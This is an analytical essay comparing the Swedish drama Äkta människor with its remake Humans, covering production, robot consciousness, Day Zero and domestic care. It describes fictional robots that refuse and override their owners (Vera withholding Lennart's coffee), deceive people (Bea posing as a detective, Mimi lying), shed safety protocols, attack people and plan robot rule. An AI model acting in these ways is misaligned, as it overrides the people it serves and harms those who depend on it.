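# Conscious robots and their fight for rights in Äkta människor and Humans

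## The two series and the world they share

*Äkta människor* is a Swedish television drama about humanlike household robots and the families who own them. The title means "real humans", which is also the name of a political movement in the series that wants to get rid of the robots. The screenwriter and actor Lars Lundström created it for the public broadcaster SVT, which showed it in two seasons of ten hour-long episodes each between January 2012 and February 2014. *Humans* is the English-language remake, created by Sam Vincent and Jonathan Brackley, who had earlier written for the BBC spy drama *Spooks*. It ran on Channel 4 in Britain and the cable network AMC in the United States for three series of eight episodes each, from June 2015 to July 2018.

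Both series are set in an otherwise ordinary present day in which people buy robots to cook, clean, care for the elderly and do dull warehouse jobs. Nearly all the robots have no feelings or desires. A few are conscious because their inventor wrote a program that makes them so, and they live in hiding. Thieves capture one of them, install new software that suppresses her personality and pass her on to a shop, where an unsuspecting father gets her and takes her home to his family.

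### From SVT to Channel 4 and AMC

Lundström had no particular interest in science fiction. Fau (2014), in *Human or robot?*, an interview for the news agency AFP, reports that Lundström could not remember where the idea for the series came from, though it may have come from one of the humanlike robots that engineers have built in Japan. He had deliberately avoided science fiction for fear of its influence, and he regarded his ignorance of it as a strength. His team talked to a robotics researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm but could use nothing they learned, because real technology lagged so far behind the script.

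In November 2011, two months before Äkta människor premiered in Sweden, the production group Shine bought the international distribution rights from SVT, and its subsidiary Kudos took on the English-language remake, according to Nordisk Film & TV Fond, a Nordic fund that had supported the series. The Swedish production company, Matador Film, stayed on as a partner.

*Äkta människor* premiered on SVT1 on 22 January 2012. The second season began on 1 December 2013, although some summaries say October. Nordisk Film & TV Fond announced the December date in its introduction to an interview with Lundström. The episode list in TheTVDB's *Äkta människor* (2011), a user-edited page, gives the same date and lists the last episode on 2 February 2014. Lundström wrote the whole first season himself. For the second, he and Alex Haridi worked out the storyline together and wrote five scripts each.

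Lundström was working on a third season of *Äkta människor* by the time the second aired, but it was never made. In July 2014 he told Fau that production was expensive and money was hard to find. That November he had an outline and some scripts but was not very optimistic. *Äkta människor (2012-2014) Real Humans*, a short review from the University of Sydney, points out that the last Swedish episode ends with a teaser for the continuation.

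In April 2014 Channel 4 announced Kudos's *Humans* as a co-production with Xbox Entertainment Studios, Microsoft's television unit, which was to show the series on Xbox in North America while Channel 4 showed it in Britain. Three months later Microsoft decided to close the unit. By September AMC was in final talks to take over the American rights, according to TBI Vision's *AMC to replace Xbox on Channel 4 drama Humans* (2014). When AMC confirmed the deal, filming was due to start that autumn. The first episode aired on Channel 4 on 14 June 2015 and on AMC two weeks later.

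*Humans* also ended before its story was finished. News of the cancellation came on 20 May 2019, ten months after the last episode. In TVLine's *Humans Cancelled After 3 Seasons* (2019), Vincent and Brackley admitted leaving storylines unresolved and said they had always written the show that way. By then a Mandarin adaptation was under way. Endemol Shine China and Croton Media made it in Shanghai, with Kudos and Matador again involved. According to World Screen's *Humans Being Remade in China*, it keeps the narrative of the English series but moves it to 2035. The streaming platforms Tencent Video and iQiyi released it in February 2021.

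### Hubots and synths

Characters in the Swedish series call the robots hubots, a blend of "human" and "robot", while those in the British remake call them synths. Apart from the robots, everything on screen, including the cars, phones and kitchens, belongs to the time of filming. Neither series begins by explaining how the robots came about. Vincent told Jon Creamer of the trade magazine *Televisual* that Lundström had considered opening with their arrival but dropped the idea. The remake followed the same approach. Brackley worked on the rough assumption that somebody had invented synths about ten years earlier.

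The robots do most kinds of routine work. Different hubot models have features for different jobs, and a hubot can learn new skills by watching people. One character has a hubot personal trainer, and another has a hubot nurse who supervises their diet and medicine. In Channel 4's *Interview with Sam Vincent and Jon Brackley, writers of Humans*, Vincent describes millions of synths in homes and workplaces and an economy that increasingly depends on them. Some owners also use the robots for sex, which is common but taboo in both worlds.

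A hubot is warm to the touch and has skin much like a person's, over metal parts and a blue fluid. People can usually still recognize one because its skin is too perfect, its hair too glossy, and its eyes an unnaturally bright blue or green. It has a data port, similar to a USB socket, at the back of the neck or in the lower back. The power button is under the left armpit, along with a cable that plugs into an ordinary wall socket. The hubot enters a sleep-like state while it charges.

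Charging is important to both plots because a conscious robot that disguises its eyes and manners still needs electricity. A pastor discovers the fugitive hubots recharging in her church, and a detective learns that his partner is a robot when he walks in on her recharging. In the third series of *Humans*, the British government plans to destroy most of the country's conscious synths by sending power surges through their chargers.

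The robots' movement also gives them away, and the actors had to learn it. SVT's production brought in mime artists. Lisette Pagler, who plays the stolen hubot, told Fau that she had to suppress every blink and scratch without becoming so mechanical that the dialogue went dead, or staying so human that nobody would believe in the robot. The remake's cast went to a "synth school" under the choreographer Dan O'Neill. Brackley wanted no quizzical tilting of the head, and compared the style he wanted to a Japanese tea ritual, with no wasted movement. Gemma Chan, who plays the corresponding synth, says in Interview's *Gemma Chan and Human Values* that the synths look and sound a little more real than the hubots do.

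All these robots are legally goods. Families buy them in showrooms, and health services and employers supply them. A software setting determines whom a robot obeys. A hubot recognises its owner, and a synth has a primary user, whose orders it must obey first. Anyone who can change this setting can therefore take control of the robot. In *Äkta människor*, the black-market dealer Silas makes himself the owner of a lost hubot this way. In *Humans*, the scientist Edwin Hobb does the same to a conscious synth, who then has to obey Hobb against his will.

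A second set of rules protects people in general. The Swedish series calls them the Asimov protocols, after the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which a robot may not injure a human, must obey, and must protect its own existence. These protocols are also only code, and there is an illegal trade in removing them. The people who do this, known as home-brewers, produce hubots that can serve as bodyguards or lovers. A small, poorly funded police unit, E-HURB, investigates crimes that involve hubots. Its British counterpart is the Special Technologies Task Force. Salomonsson Agency's *Äkta människor*, the page on which Lundström's agents present the series, lists some of the larger legal questions still open when the story begins: who is responsible for what a hubot does, whether hubots have rights, and whether anyone should pay them.

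Each world has its own slang. Swedes who sleep with hubots are called "hubbies", and people who despise hubots call them "Pacmans". In the second series of *Humans*, a "synthie" is a person, usually a teenager, who dresses and behaves like a synth, while "seraphim" are synths in the form of children. Both worlds also have places where people pay to hurt robots. The British smash clubs let customers beat synths. Hub Battle Land, which opens in the second Swedish season, is a paintball park where hubots are the targets.

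### Who corresponds to whom

Most of the main British characters have a Swedish model, often with the same first name or nearly so.

| *Äkta människor* | *Humans* | Part in the story, and what differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hans and Inger Engman, with Matilda, Tobias and Sofia | Joe and Laura Hawkins, with Mattie, Toby and Sophie | The family that takes in the stolen robot |
| Inger Engman | Laura Hawkins | Mother and lawyer, wary of the robot at first, later an advocate for robots |
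| Anita, really Mimi | Anita, really Mia | The stolen conscious robot; "Anita" is the name the family gives her |
| Leo Eischer | Leo Elster | The inventor's son, who drowned as a boy and whose father saved him with robot parts; he dies at the end of the first Swedish season and survives the remake |
| Niska | Niska | In Sweden the hard leader of the free hubots, destroyed after one season; in Britain a fugitive from a brothel who lives to the end |
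| Odi | Odi | An outdated carer whose owner will not have him scrapped |
| Vera | Vera | Odi's bossy replacement, a family purchase in Sweden and a health-service issue in Britain |
| Lennart Sollberg | George Millican | Odi's owner: Inger's widowed father in Sweden; in Britain a retired robotics researcher unrelated to the Hawkinses |
| Bea Novak | Karen Voss | A conscious robot passing as a police detective; Bea wants hubots to inherit the earth, Karen wants a human life |
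| David Eischer | David Elster | The inventor who wrote the consciousness code |

Several characters correspond more loosely. Den of Geek's *Comparing Humans to Swedish Original, Real Humans* traces the British detective Pete Drummond to two Swedish men: Roger, a warehouse worker who loses his job and his wife to hubots, and Ove Holm, the police partner whom Bea deceives. It also traces the British Niska to two separate hubots. Lennart is not a scientist, but his British counterpart, Millican, worked with Elster on the first synths. The remake therefore has a character who can explain the technology and argue about it. Vincent, talking to Channel 4, valued William Hurt's Millican for this reason.

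### The five seasons in outline

In the first season of *Äkta människor*, Leo searches for Mimi while his group of free hubots hides from the police. Matilda Engman finds Mimi's own personality beneath the new software and restores it. In the last episode, Bea destroys Niska and shoots Leo, the only one who carried the final piece of the consciousness code.

The second season begins six months later, with an incomplete copy of the code on the internet attacking hubots like a virus. Bea hunts for the missing piece and for a robot copy of David Eischer. Flash, another free hubot, now calls herself Florentine and marries a human. The season ends with a trial over her future.

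The first series of *Humans* also centres on the search for the stolen robot. Hobb captures Leo and the conscious synths, and the Hawkins family forces him to release them. The synths link their minds, assemble the complete code and entrust it to Laura, but Niska secretly keeps a copy.

Niska uploads her copy of the code at the start of the second series, and scattered synths around the world become conscious. A technology company, Qualia, begins to hunt them. At the end of the series, Mia destroys her own mind to stop a murderous synth, and Mattie Hawkins, hoping to bring her back, sends a finished version of the code to every synth on earth.

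Thousands of people and synths die on that day, which the survivors call Day Zero. A year later, in the third series, Britain keeps its conscious synths in closed settlements. Laura sits on the Dryden Commission, which will decide their fate, and there she learns of Basswood, the government's secret plan to destroy them. A mob kills Mia in front of television cameras. Mattie learns that the child she is expecting with Leo will be part human and part synthetic.

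### What the remake kept, and where it left the Swedish plot

The outlines show that the two stories diverge early. Brackley told the blog Film vs Book (2015) that he and Vincent took their cues from the first couple of Swedish episodes, and that the characters then went in other directions without the writers consciously deciding it. In the interview with Channel 4, he said they had seen the entire Swedish series, though a long time before.

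*Humans* keeps the stolen robot in the family kitchen, the old man who hides his worn-out carer, the inventor's half-robot son and the fugitives he leads, all from the opening of *Äkta människor*. It also drops a good deal, including a storyline in which the fugitives shelter with a pastor and her wife. One of them, Gordon, takes up the Bible and tries to attend a service, but the congregation throws him out. The first series of *Humans* has nothing similar, and its conscious synths are fewer and behave more like siblings. The premise also changed slightly during production. Channel 4 and AMC both announced a series about a family that buys a refurbished synth, but in the finished version Joe believes Anita is new, and the discovery that she is at least fourteen years old is one of the first signs that something is wrong.

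The two series differ most in what happens to the code. In *Äkta människor* it stays broken and makes hubots ill when it escapes, so only a few remain conscious and the second season can stay close to one family, one marriage and one trial. In *Humans* the code works, and every synth has it by the end of the second series. In Channel 4's *Interview with Humans creators Sam Vincent and Jon Brackley*, Brackley described that series as much bigger and more global, with a first episode that moves between Berlin, San Francisco and Britain. The third series then has to deal with a whole population of conscious robots, which *Äkta människor* never reached.

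The creators describe their aims in similar words but with different emphasis. Lundström's premise was the question of what a human being is. He told Nordisk Film & TV Fond that the second season builds up to the question of whether a machine could live in society as a normal citizen. He had read in a Japanese magazine on artificial intelligence that no precise criteria for being human exist, and he thought that anyone who set such criteria could also manufacture humans in the legal sense, which he considered very dangerous. Vincent and Brackley put more emphasis on the owners. Vincent told Creamer that there is only one robot story, about what the machines will do to us. Lundström's domestic setting appealed to him because it let him write about what technology does to people instead. Brackley wondered what remains of a person who has handed over the job, the cooking and the children.

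Speaking about the first series, both writers also insisted that they were not judging this world and wanted to show neither a utopia nor a dystopia. That description fits the first series, in which Odi comforts Millican and Anita really does help the Hawkinses for a time. It is harder to apply to the third series, in which a British government organises a massacre.

Lundström seems to have had mixed feelings about the remake. He told The Independent that he was disappointed that British viewers would first see his story as an adaptation, and called the decision "weird" because he thought the British in particular would feel at home with the original. He was still an executive producer of *Humans*, and Chan told Interview that Lundström loved it.

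## How a robot becomes conscious

A robot in either series becomes conscious when somebody runs a particular program on it. The robot keeps its body and memories, but can now feel, want things and refuse orders. The writers explain little about why this should work. *Robots as Imagined in the Television Series Humans* (Wicclair, 2018), an article for bioethicists, quotes a television interview from the first episode of *Humans* in which a scientist asks how anyone could "replicate something we hardly understand in ourselves". The scientist lists love, fear, anger, forgetting and dreaming as problems that engineers would have to solve first, and concludes that synths are just machines, although Elster's conscious synths have existed for years by then.

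### Eischer's code

An ordinary hubot can have only one emotion at a time. David Eischer's code lets a hubot have several at once and balance them. This makes some sense, because a hubot that is both loyal and frightened has to weigh those emotions to decide what to do, which a hubot with only one emotion does not. But the code does not explain why making that decision should feel like anything to the hubot.

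Eischer reprogrammed a small group of hubots in this way. Mimi has a tattoo-like mark on her arm that shows she is one of his "children", and she calls him "our liberator". These hubots have desires and plans but little experience of the world, and they often misread people.

Eischer hid the last sequence of the code in the biological part of Leo's brain to keep the code from getting out. It is stored as a memory of sound, so anyone who wants it has to get Leo to say it. An intelligence official threatens to kill him for it. Bea, who already has a copy of the rest, asks him to whisper it and then shoots him, perhaps because he asked her to. Viewers do not learn whether he told her. In the second season, Mimi turns out to have the sequence, and she lies about it when Bea asks.

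The virus in the second season gets out when Tobias Engman accidentally opens an incomplete copy of the code that gave Mimi her mind. It makes hubots break down, sometimes violently, rather than making them partly conscious. Inger sees this on a train shortly after a government official has assured her that no such code exists. Mimi tests clean at first but later falls ill as the virus destroys her mind. According to Theme Ontology's *Episode 9 story*, a catalogue entry on the episode's themes, she eventually has to put herself into the hubot equivalent of a coma.

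Hubots in *Äkta människor* can also gain a will of their own without the code. Therese, the Engmans' neighbour, owns a hubot trainer named Rick. Leo, working undercover in a black-market shop, removes Rick's Asimov protocols and improves his sexual functions, and Rick soon begins to act on his own wishes. *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)*, an article in the French science magazine *CNRS Le Journal*, points out that he becomes reluctant to raise the arm that hides his power button. By the end of the second season he is armed and refuses to submit to any human. It is hard to say whether Rick feels anything or merely lacks the rules that used to stop him. Leo has also partly freed Max, a handyman model, from his programming. The British writers leave much less room for robots like Rick.

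### Elster's program

In *Humans*, David Elster built Mia to look after Leo, and then made Max, Fred and Niska. He made Karen separately, as a replacement for his dead wife, Beatrice. Leo and the other synths rejected her. Elster told them he had destroyed her, and then killed himself.

David Elster had split the consciousness program among the whole family, including Karen. Leo tries to run it from his laptop and finds that it needs the whole group. Hobb links his captives' minds to extract it but gets an incomplete program, because he does not know that Karen carries a part. Nobody can make another conscious robot until the family takes back Karen, whom it threw out. When she joins them in an abandoned church, she tries to use the link to shut down every mind in it, including her own. Mia talks her out of it, and the group completes the program.

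Vector's *Humans (C4 2015-2018)* (2020), a review from the British Science Fiction Association, points out that becoming conscious also frees a synth from its "very Asimovian constraints". Elster seems to have seen the danger. In the third episode, Wicclair noticed a copy of Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* that Elster had inscribed to Niska with the medical maxim *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm". Elster could have relied on code to restrain an ordinary synth, but he could only ask Niska not to do harm, and she has already killed a man by the time the book appears on screen.

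### Day Zero

Niska's upload wakes only scattered synths, among them Ten, an industrial worker in Bolivia, and Hester, who has a similar job in Britain. The program the family assembled in the church was evidently incomplete. Mattie uses the copy her mother was keeping to wake Odi, whom she has rescued from a scrapheap. She then completes the program so that it can wake every synth at once.

Mattie releases the consciousness code, at Niska's urging, to bring back Mia. After Hester stabbed Leo and left him brain-dead, Mia triggered chips that Qualia had put in both synths' heads, wiping both their minds. The code revives Mia, but it also revives Hester, whom Niska then kills. It also makes the world's other synths conscious, without anyone having asked them or the people who depend on them.

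Plot summaries usually mention thousands of deaths, but the figures for the third series are far larger. Channel 4's *Humans Series Three Synopsis* says that almost 500 million synths could suddenly think and feel, and that over 100,000 humans died. ScreenSpy's recap of the first episode estimates 110,000 human deaths. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Humans* gives the same figure and adds that more than 100 million synths also died, though the people in the story care more about the humans. If the Channel 4 and Sci-Fi Bulletin figures are right, Day Zero killed more than one in five synths, and about 900 synths for every human.

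Many of the people died because a machine they relied on stopped doing its job. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 1 review* describes a news montage in which synth-operated planes fall out of the sky and synth-operated factories burn. Gizmodo adds that angry synths caused some of the deaths. The disaster therefore came partly from the synths' anger and partly from how much work people had given them, since the planes would have crashed even if all the synths had been peaceful when they woke at the same moment.

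### Mimi, Mia and Anita

The stolen robot, who has the Anita software running on top of her own mind, is the first test of what the code does. In the Swedish version, Matilda only has to switch on an "unknown" second operating system, and Mimi comes back at once with her memory intact.

Mia comes back more slowly. Anita smiles when she hears that the family is taking her back to the shop. When Mattie copies her data to a laptop, she grabs Mattie's wrist and looks afraid. Later, in the car, Mia briefly breaks through and tells Mattie to take her to Leo, who eventually restores her. These moments suggest that Mia had been there all along, unable to speak. If so, the Anita software left her conscious and only took away her control of her body, while everyone around her mistook her for an ordinary synth.

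In the second series Mia does the same thing to herself. When Ed, the café owner she loves, tries to sell her to Qualia, she restores the Anita personality to escape. As Anita she reaches the Hawkinses, who bring Mia back. She can now use the personality that thieves once forced on her as a disguise, but only because she knows people who can reverse the change.

### Fred, Karen and Odi

Hobb wants synths that are conscious and obedient, so he makes himself Fred's primary user. He plans to take the other captives apart. Hobb's code stops Fred from hurting him, though Fred can still hate him. Den of Geek's *Humans series 1 and 2 recap* describes Fred overriding his programming at one point and electrocuting Hobb. But Leo cannot remove the code, which also lets Hobb track Fred, so the others have to leave Fred behind.

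Hobb believes that a maker may decide how much freedom his creation gets. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues against this kind of view. It holds that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration, and that having made it would not reduce a person's duties to it and would probably add to them. Fred's case also shows that consciousness and freedom can be controlled separately in this world, so Vector's formula is slightly too simple. In the second Swedish season, Bea similarly makes Mimi repeat phrases that apparently override Mimi's resistance to Bea's plans for hubot rule.

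Karen's case is harder. She asks Niska, and then Leo, to kill her. In the second series she lets her battery run down, but Sam, a child synth she has taken in, reactivates her, and she asks him to help her die. Sam's awakening on Day Zero stops the attempt. In the third series she reveals herself to a hostile crowd so that Sam can get away, and dies. Den of Geek's *Humans Season 3 Episode 4 review* raises two possibilities about that scene, that she overrode her core programming to put herself in danger or that she found a loophole in it. Either would mean that conscious synths still have a rule of self-preservation, which would explain why Karen keeps asking others to help her die. The show's writers do not seem to apply the rule strictly, since Mia can destroy her own mind to stop Hester.

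Odi does not want to be conscious. He was a carer whose owner has died, and after Mattie wakes him he cannot find a purpose of his own, so he restores himself to his factory settings. Mattie meant the code as a gift, and Odi is the only character in either series who rejects it. Day Zero should then have woken him again against his wishes, which, according to Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 8 review*, had bothered fans since the second series ended. He returns in the finale with purple eyes and someone else's mind.

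### Copied minds

The mind in Odi's body belongs to V. The scientist Athena Morrow made V by digitising the mind of her comatose daughter, without Elster's program, so there is more than one way to make a conscious machine. Athena tries to move V into the body of a captured conscious synth and fails. After her daughter dies, Athena tells V what V really is. By the end of the second series, Athena has come to believe that conscious synths deserve the same rights as humans. She gives up on giving V a body and lets her go. On Day Zero, V hears the synths' pain, deletes the consciousness code and takes over Odi. V cannot have deleted the code from the synths themselves, because the survivors stay conscious. Den of Geek's reviewer found this a neat ending for Odi. It spares him a second life he did not want, though V also uses another synth's body, which Athena had decided not to do.

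*Äkta människor* includes copies of two men. One is Lennart, who learns in hospital that his insurance entitles him to a digital clone of his personality, to be put into a hubot when he dies. The clone arrives by parcel and soon quarrels with Lennart's son-in-law, Hans. Lennart's grandchildren, Matilda and Tobias, and their friend Betty then install Eischer's code in it. They evidently think that a copy of Lennart's personality, including his stubbornness, can still lack whatever the code provides. In this story, a hubot can have a man's personality without being conscious, and his relatives could easily miss the difference.

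Jonas Boberg, the hubot dealer, has been badly burned by a bomb. To save himself, he buys a hubot clone of himself and plans to transfer his consciousness into it. He activates a clone of David Eischer to get the code. But software is normally moved by copying, and even a perfect copy would leave the original Jonas in his injured body. Lennart's clone avoids this problem only because Lennart is already dead.

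Mattie's part-synthetic child adds inheritance as a way to become conscious, alongside installation and copying. However, Channel 4 describes the child's father, Leo, as entirely human by then, with all his synth parts removed.

### What the code means for ordinary robots

Before Day Zero, nearly all the robots in both series go without a program of this kind. They keep cooking and lifting boxes, and even the characters who fight for the conscious robots mostly accept this. As Wicclair notes, Laura denies that non-sentient synths have rights. Many philosophers would agree with her, since on a common view a being has moral status only if it can feel, and so making an unfeeling robot work day and night wrongs nobody.

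A robot that becomes conscious can suffer from how people treated it before it could feel anything. Agnes, a synth who worked as a clown at children's parties, wakes on Day Zero inside a chest where her owner had locked her away as a piece of equipment. She is terrified, and never gets over her fear of the dark and of small spaces. Sonya Cassidy, who plays Hester, explained in Paste's *Humans Star Sonya Cassidy on Attending “Synth School”* that Hester could not process any of her life before she woke, but that all of it was stored as memory. What Hester remembers of humans is mistreatment, which could not hurt her feelings at the time because she had none, but which makes her suffer after she wakes and shapes who she becomes.

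Owners cannot reliably tell conscious synths from ordinary ones either. The Hawkinses mistake Anita for an ordinary synth. After Day Zero, manufacturers sell orange-eyed synths as safe, and the eye colour is supposed to show that they are not conscious. The Dryden Commission gives Laura one of them, Stanley, to help in the house and guard her. When he angrily defends her from an attacker, she realises that he is conscious.

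Once the code exists, uploading it can make any ordinary synth conscious. The family in the church could have woken them all but chose to lock the program away. One could call that a betrayal, since it leaves millions of potential people in service. The best argument for their choice is Odi, who would rather not have woken, and an unconscious machine can't be asked what it would prefer. It is difficult to see how something that feels nothing could be owed consciousness, but anyone who wakes it takes on a duty to the conscious being that results, which Mattie understands only after Day Zero.

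Time's *When the Most Human Human Isn't Actually Human* asks what people would owe androids that only simulate feelings, and calls this the question that haunts *Humans*. Laura gives part of an answer, without mentioning consciousness, when she objects to Joe's description of Anita as a sex toy. She says Anita lives in their house, looks after their children and saved their son's life. Similarly, in *The Rights of Machines*, the philosopher Gunkel complains that writing on healthcare robots focuses on controlling them to protect human rights and leaves out the robots' own moral standing. This is a reason to ask what people owe ordinary synths, though a robot's usefulness to a family does not show that it can suffer.

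The distinction between conscious and ordinary robots is a reasonably good account of who can be hurt, but a much weaker guide for owners, who do not know which kind of robot they have or how long it will stay that kind.

### Objections to the idea

The story also assumes that a conscious robot will want to be free. The University of Sydney review of the Swedish series reads this as Hegel's idea that consciousness seeks autonomy. *The Robot as Other*, which draws on Jean-Paul Sartre to study *Humans* and the American series *Almost Human*, finds that both series give their robots traits people associate with human consciousness, such as emotions, individuality and free will. In *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, DeFalco (2020) writes that the hubots "want what liberal humanists want", namely freedom, autonomy, independence and power, and asks why they could not want something stranger,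 such as collaboration and care.

DeFalco offers a partial defence herself. People built the hubots in the shape of women, servants and nurses, so a lack of imagination is not the only reason they face the same barriers as women and servants. A being that somebody can sell, switch off or scrap has an obvious reason to want independence, whatever else it wants. Odi and Karen do not fit the pattern anyway. Both are free of an owner when they decide they would rather not go on.

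Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, rejects the idea that a robot can become conscious. He told CNRS Le Journal that nobody can even define consciousness in humans. Engineers might one day build a machine that looks conscious from the outside, with plans and initiative, but he would not accept that as proof of consciousness. He can program a robot to say "ouch" when he bumps into it, and people will then project their own feelings onto what is only calculation.

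This is a good warning about the robots people may buy, and it applies to Rick and to Lennart's clone. It is a weaker objection to Mia's story. DeFalco quotes a member of a pro-hubot group in *Äkta människor* who says, "Your brain is a chemical computer." Anyone who thinks calculation rules out feeling has to explain why the human brain is an exception. Nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly either. Schwitzgebel and Garza do not need a test for consciousness, since they claim only that conscious robots are possible and say what people would owe them. A story can stipulate that a robot is conscious, so viewers, who see Mia's memories, know that she is, while the Hawkinses have to guess.

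Religion Dispatches' *The Problem with AMC’s Sci-Fi Hit Humans* objects to the robots' bodies rather than the consciousness code. It argues that building a humanlike telephone operator with an earpiece and microphone makes little sense when software could do the job without ears or a mouth. It also argues that a sensible manufacturer would not put so much intelligence into one expensive body, since a robot vacuum cleaner, a home operating system and a self-driving car could share the work, and each would be easier to replace. The machines that were taking over jobs when the first series aired looked like computers, robotic arms and animals, and the essay raises the concern that androids on television distract people from them.

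The essay could take this criticism further. Everything the code does in these stories depends on one mind living in one body. Mia can be trapped, Karen can long for death and Agnes can wake in a chest because each has a body in one place. If a household's intelligence were spread over a vacuum cleaner, a car and a server, it would be unclear who had woken up, or how many minds had. The essay grants that the android is a powerful literary device, and this is probably the best defence of using one, since a family can argue with Anita across a kitchen table. *Humans* does have one mind that lives on a network, V, but in the finale the writers put her in Odi's body so that Niska can talk to her.

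## The robot as servant and carer in the home

The Engmans and the Hawkinses get Anita to help in the house, and they are already arguing about how to treat her before any of them finds out that she is conscious. Each series also has an old man who hides his worn-out robot carer from the people who want to scrap it, although as far as anyone knows this robot feels nothing. In both the families' and the old men's homes, people become attached to the robot before they wonder whether it has a mind, if they ever do.

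### How Anita joins the family

Hellstrand, Koistinen and Orning (2019), in *Real Humans?*, a study of care work and immitigration in *Äkta människor*, describe the family's robot as a bonus that comes while they are looking for a replacement for Odi, the broken carer of Inger's father. In *Fact and Fiction in a Robotic Society from a Feminist Perspective*, an article in the Polish journal *Zagadnienia Rodzajów Literackich*, Kiczkowski (2020) writes that Hans, who does most of the housework, decides on his own to buy a robot so that he can spend more and better time with his family. Both accounts could be true if Hans took the free robot because he wanted the help. Inger disapproves at first.

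In *Humans*, Joe is left with three children and all the housework while Laura is away for work. He gives up trying to keep up, takes Sophie to a showroom and deliberately buys a synth, Anita. Laura is furious that he did not consult her, and she is also afraid of synths. Portside's *This New TV Show About The Robot Uprising Reminds Us How Complicated*, an essay that compares the remake with real domestic work, criticises Joe for having "opted out of doing the work by outsourcing it". This is a little harsh, since Joe had been doing the work until then, but he does spend money to avoid arguing with Laura about who does what.

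Anita cleans, cooks, helps with homework and minds the youngest child. Hellstrand and her co-authors note that the Swedish Anita wears a shirt dress and a hair band, and looks like a mix of a maid and a nurse from an earlier time. Sophie, who chooses the name Anita in the remake, adores her. Mattie dislikes her and fears that synths will soon make her own education useless. In *ABC2’s ‘Humans’ Turns Our Reliance On Technology Into Civil Rights Sci-Fi*, a Junkee article on the remake's first series, the critic Mel Campbell picks out the moment when Mattie tells her family that a slave is "exactly what she is". Mattie is hardly speaking up for Anita, but this turns out to be an accurate description of Mia's situation.

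### The bedtime story

In both series, the family's youngest daughter soon prefers the robot to her mother at bedtime. In the first Swedish episode, Sofia asks whether Anita can read to her instead of her mother, Inger. Inger says she will do it, but Sofia answers that Anita is never in a hurry. When Inger explains that she is a little tired, Sofia replies that her mother is always tired. Inger makes her choose, and Sofia chooses Anita. As Anita begins to read, Sofia asks her whether she ever sleeps. In the remake, Sophie gives almost the same reason for her preference, saying that Anita "doesn't rush".

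Kiczkowski reads the Swedish scene as a test of which parts of motherhood a machine can take over. Hans hands over the chores without worrying about losing his place as a father or husband. Inger has been out at work all day, and feels guilty about the time she has missed and jealous of the machine, which has time to spare. Sofia's actual complaint is about Inger's hurry and tiredness, which come from her job. The scene is painful because Inger believes a good mother would have found the time.

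Laura's position in the family weakens at the table as well. When Joe jokes about microchips, Anita keeps laughing, which unnerves Laura. At night Laura finds Anita watching Sophie sleep and tells her firmly that this is a mother's job. Later Anita carries the sleeping girl out for a walk in the rain, brings her back and changes her pyjamas. When Laura asks about it, Anita denies it. Laura rings a helpline. She also tries to win over her elder daughter, Mattie, by defending her when the school suspects her of hacking one of its synths. After Anita cuddles Sophie without a parent's permission, Laura decides to take Anita back to the shop.

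These scenes mix two kinds of threat. Any synth could read a story slowly, because synths do not get tired, but an ordinary synth would presumably not take a child out to look at the night and kiss her head, as Mia would. The A.V. Club sums up the second episode as Anita "sticking her tongue out at Laura". Laura is right that something is wrong with this synth, although her jealousy makes it easy for Joe to dismiss her. The Hawkinses are a poor guide to life with an ordinary care robot, because the behaviour that alarms Laura most comes from Mia, a person nobody knows is in the house.

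### How the family comes to defend her

Laura never manages to return Anita. Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 3 Recap* (2018) describes Joe and Toby coming home from a bike ride to find Mattie holding a crying Sophie. Toby cycles after Laura's car and forgets to watch for traffic, and Anita throws herself in front of an oncoming vehicle to save him.

Laura softens but still does not trust Anita, and looks online for a way to check a synth for illegal modifications. The most popular modification lets synths feel pain. Anita responds to the test by pushing a toothpick into her own eye. Laura apologises, though the test has shown her only that nobody has modified Anita to feel pain. Mia is conscious and could still pass it.

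Anita then persuades Sophie to let her mother read the bedtime story, and later admits that she thought Laura was sad. Queer Horror Movies, a review site, calls their talk the first step in a reconciliation. PopOptiq sees some empathy in Anita's insistence that Laura should read, but is unsure whether it comes from her programming or from the consciousness underneath. A well-designed synth might do the same without being conscious, since a family would return one that made the mother miserable. Laura cannot know which explanation is true, but she begins to treat Anita better.

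Mattie's change of mind begins at her laptop, where she posts the strange code on a forum after Anita has cried out to her that she is there. She wants to see whether anyone can explain it, and Leo recognises it as Mia's. In the Swedish family, Tobias becomes Anita's protector, and at one point he stops a group of boys who are assaulting her. Hellstrand and her co-authors, however, find the Engmans' care for Anita "fragile and erratic" and think that she gives far more than she gets. Tobias knows how little his feelings count, since his parents own Anita and could sell her. In *I Try to Tell Myself That It’s a Machine*, a study of love between humans and hubots in the series, Hallqvist (2021) quotes him telling a therapist that his life would feel over if they sold her.

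### Children who behave like synths

By the second series of *Humans*, Sophie has begun to speak and behave in the flat manner of a synth. Toby tries to befriend Renie, a synthie at his school.

Sophie's imitation is easy to understand. The most patient adult she has known never raised her voice or looked upset, and a small child could well conclude that good people behave this way. Renie, a teenager, may adopt the manner more as protection, because nobody asks a synth how it feels. Both children are fictional, and real children copy all sorts of things without lasting harm. Still, the writers have noticed something that people debating care robots can miss when they consider only whether a machine keeps a child safe and fed. Children also learn from their carers how to show feelings, which an ordinary synth doesn't have.

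The children are also the quickest to take the robot's side. Sophie cries for Anita and Toby risks his life for her while their mother still treats her as a faulty product.

### Odi and Vera

Lennart's hubot, Odi, breaks down in a supermarket early in the first Swedish episode. Odi looks like a boyish, naive young man. He has kept Lennart company on fishing trips and while designing boats, and he remembers things that Lennart is starting to forget. Lennart tells his family he has got rid of Odi but hides him in the basement. Hans gets Lennart a new hubot, Vera, whose makers sell her as a "geriatric hubot". She looks like a large, matronly woman and wears enormous glasses and a frilly apron.

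Vera and Lennart soon quarrel about coffee. He asks for some, but she refuses because he has high blood pressure, which she measured while he was asleep, and offers tea instead. When he demands his coffee and asks her to leave him alone in his own kitchen, she cites his blood pressure again and advises him not to get agitated. He calls her a bitch, and she serves the tea.

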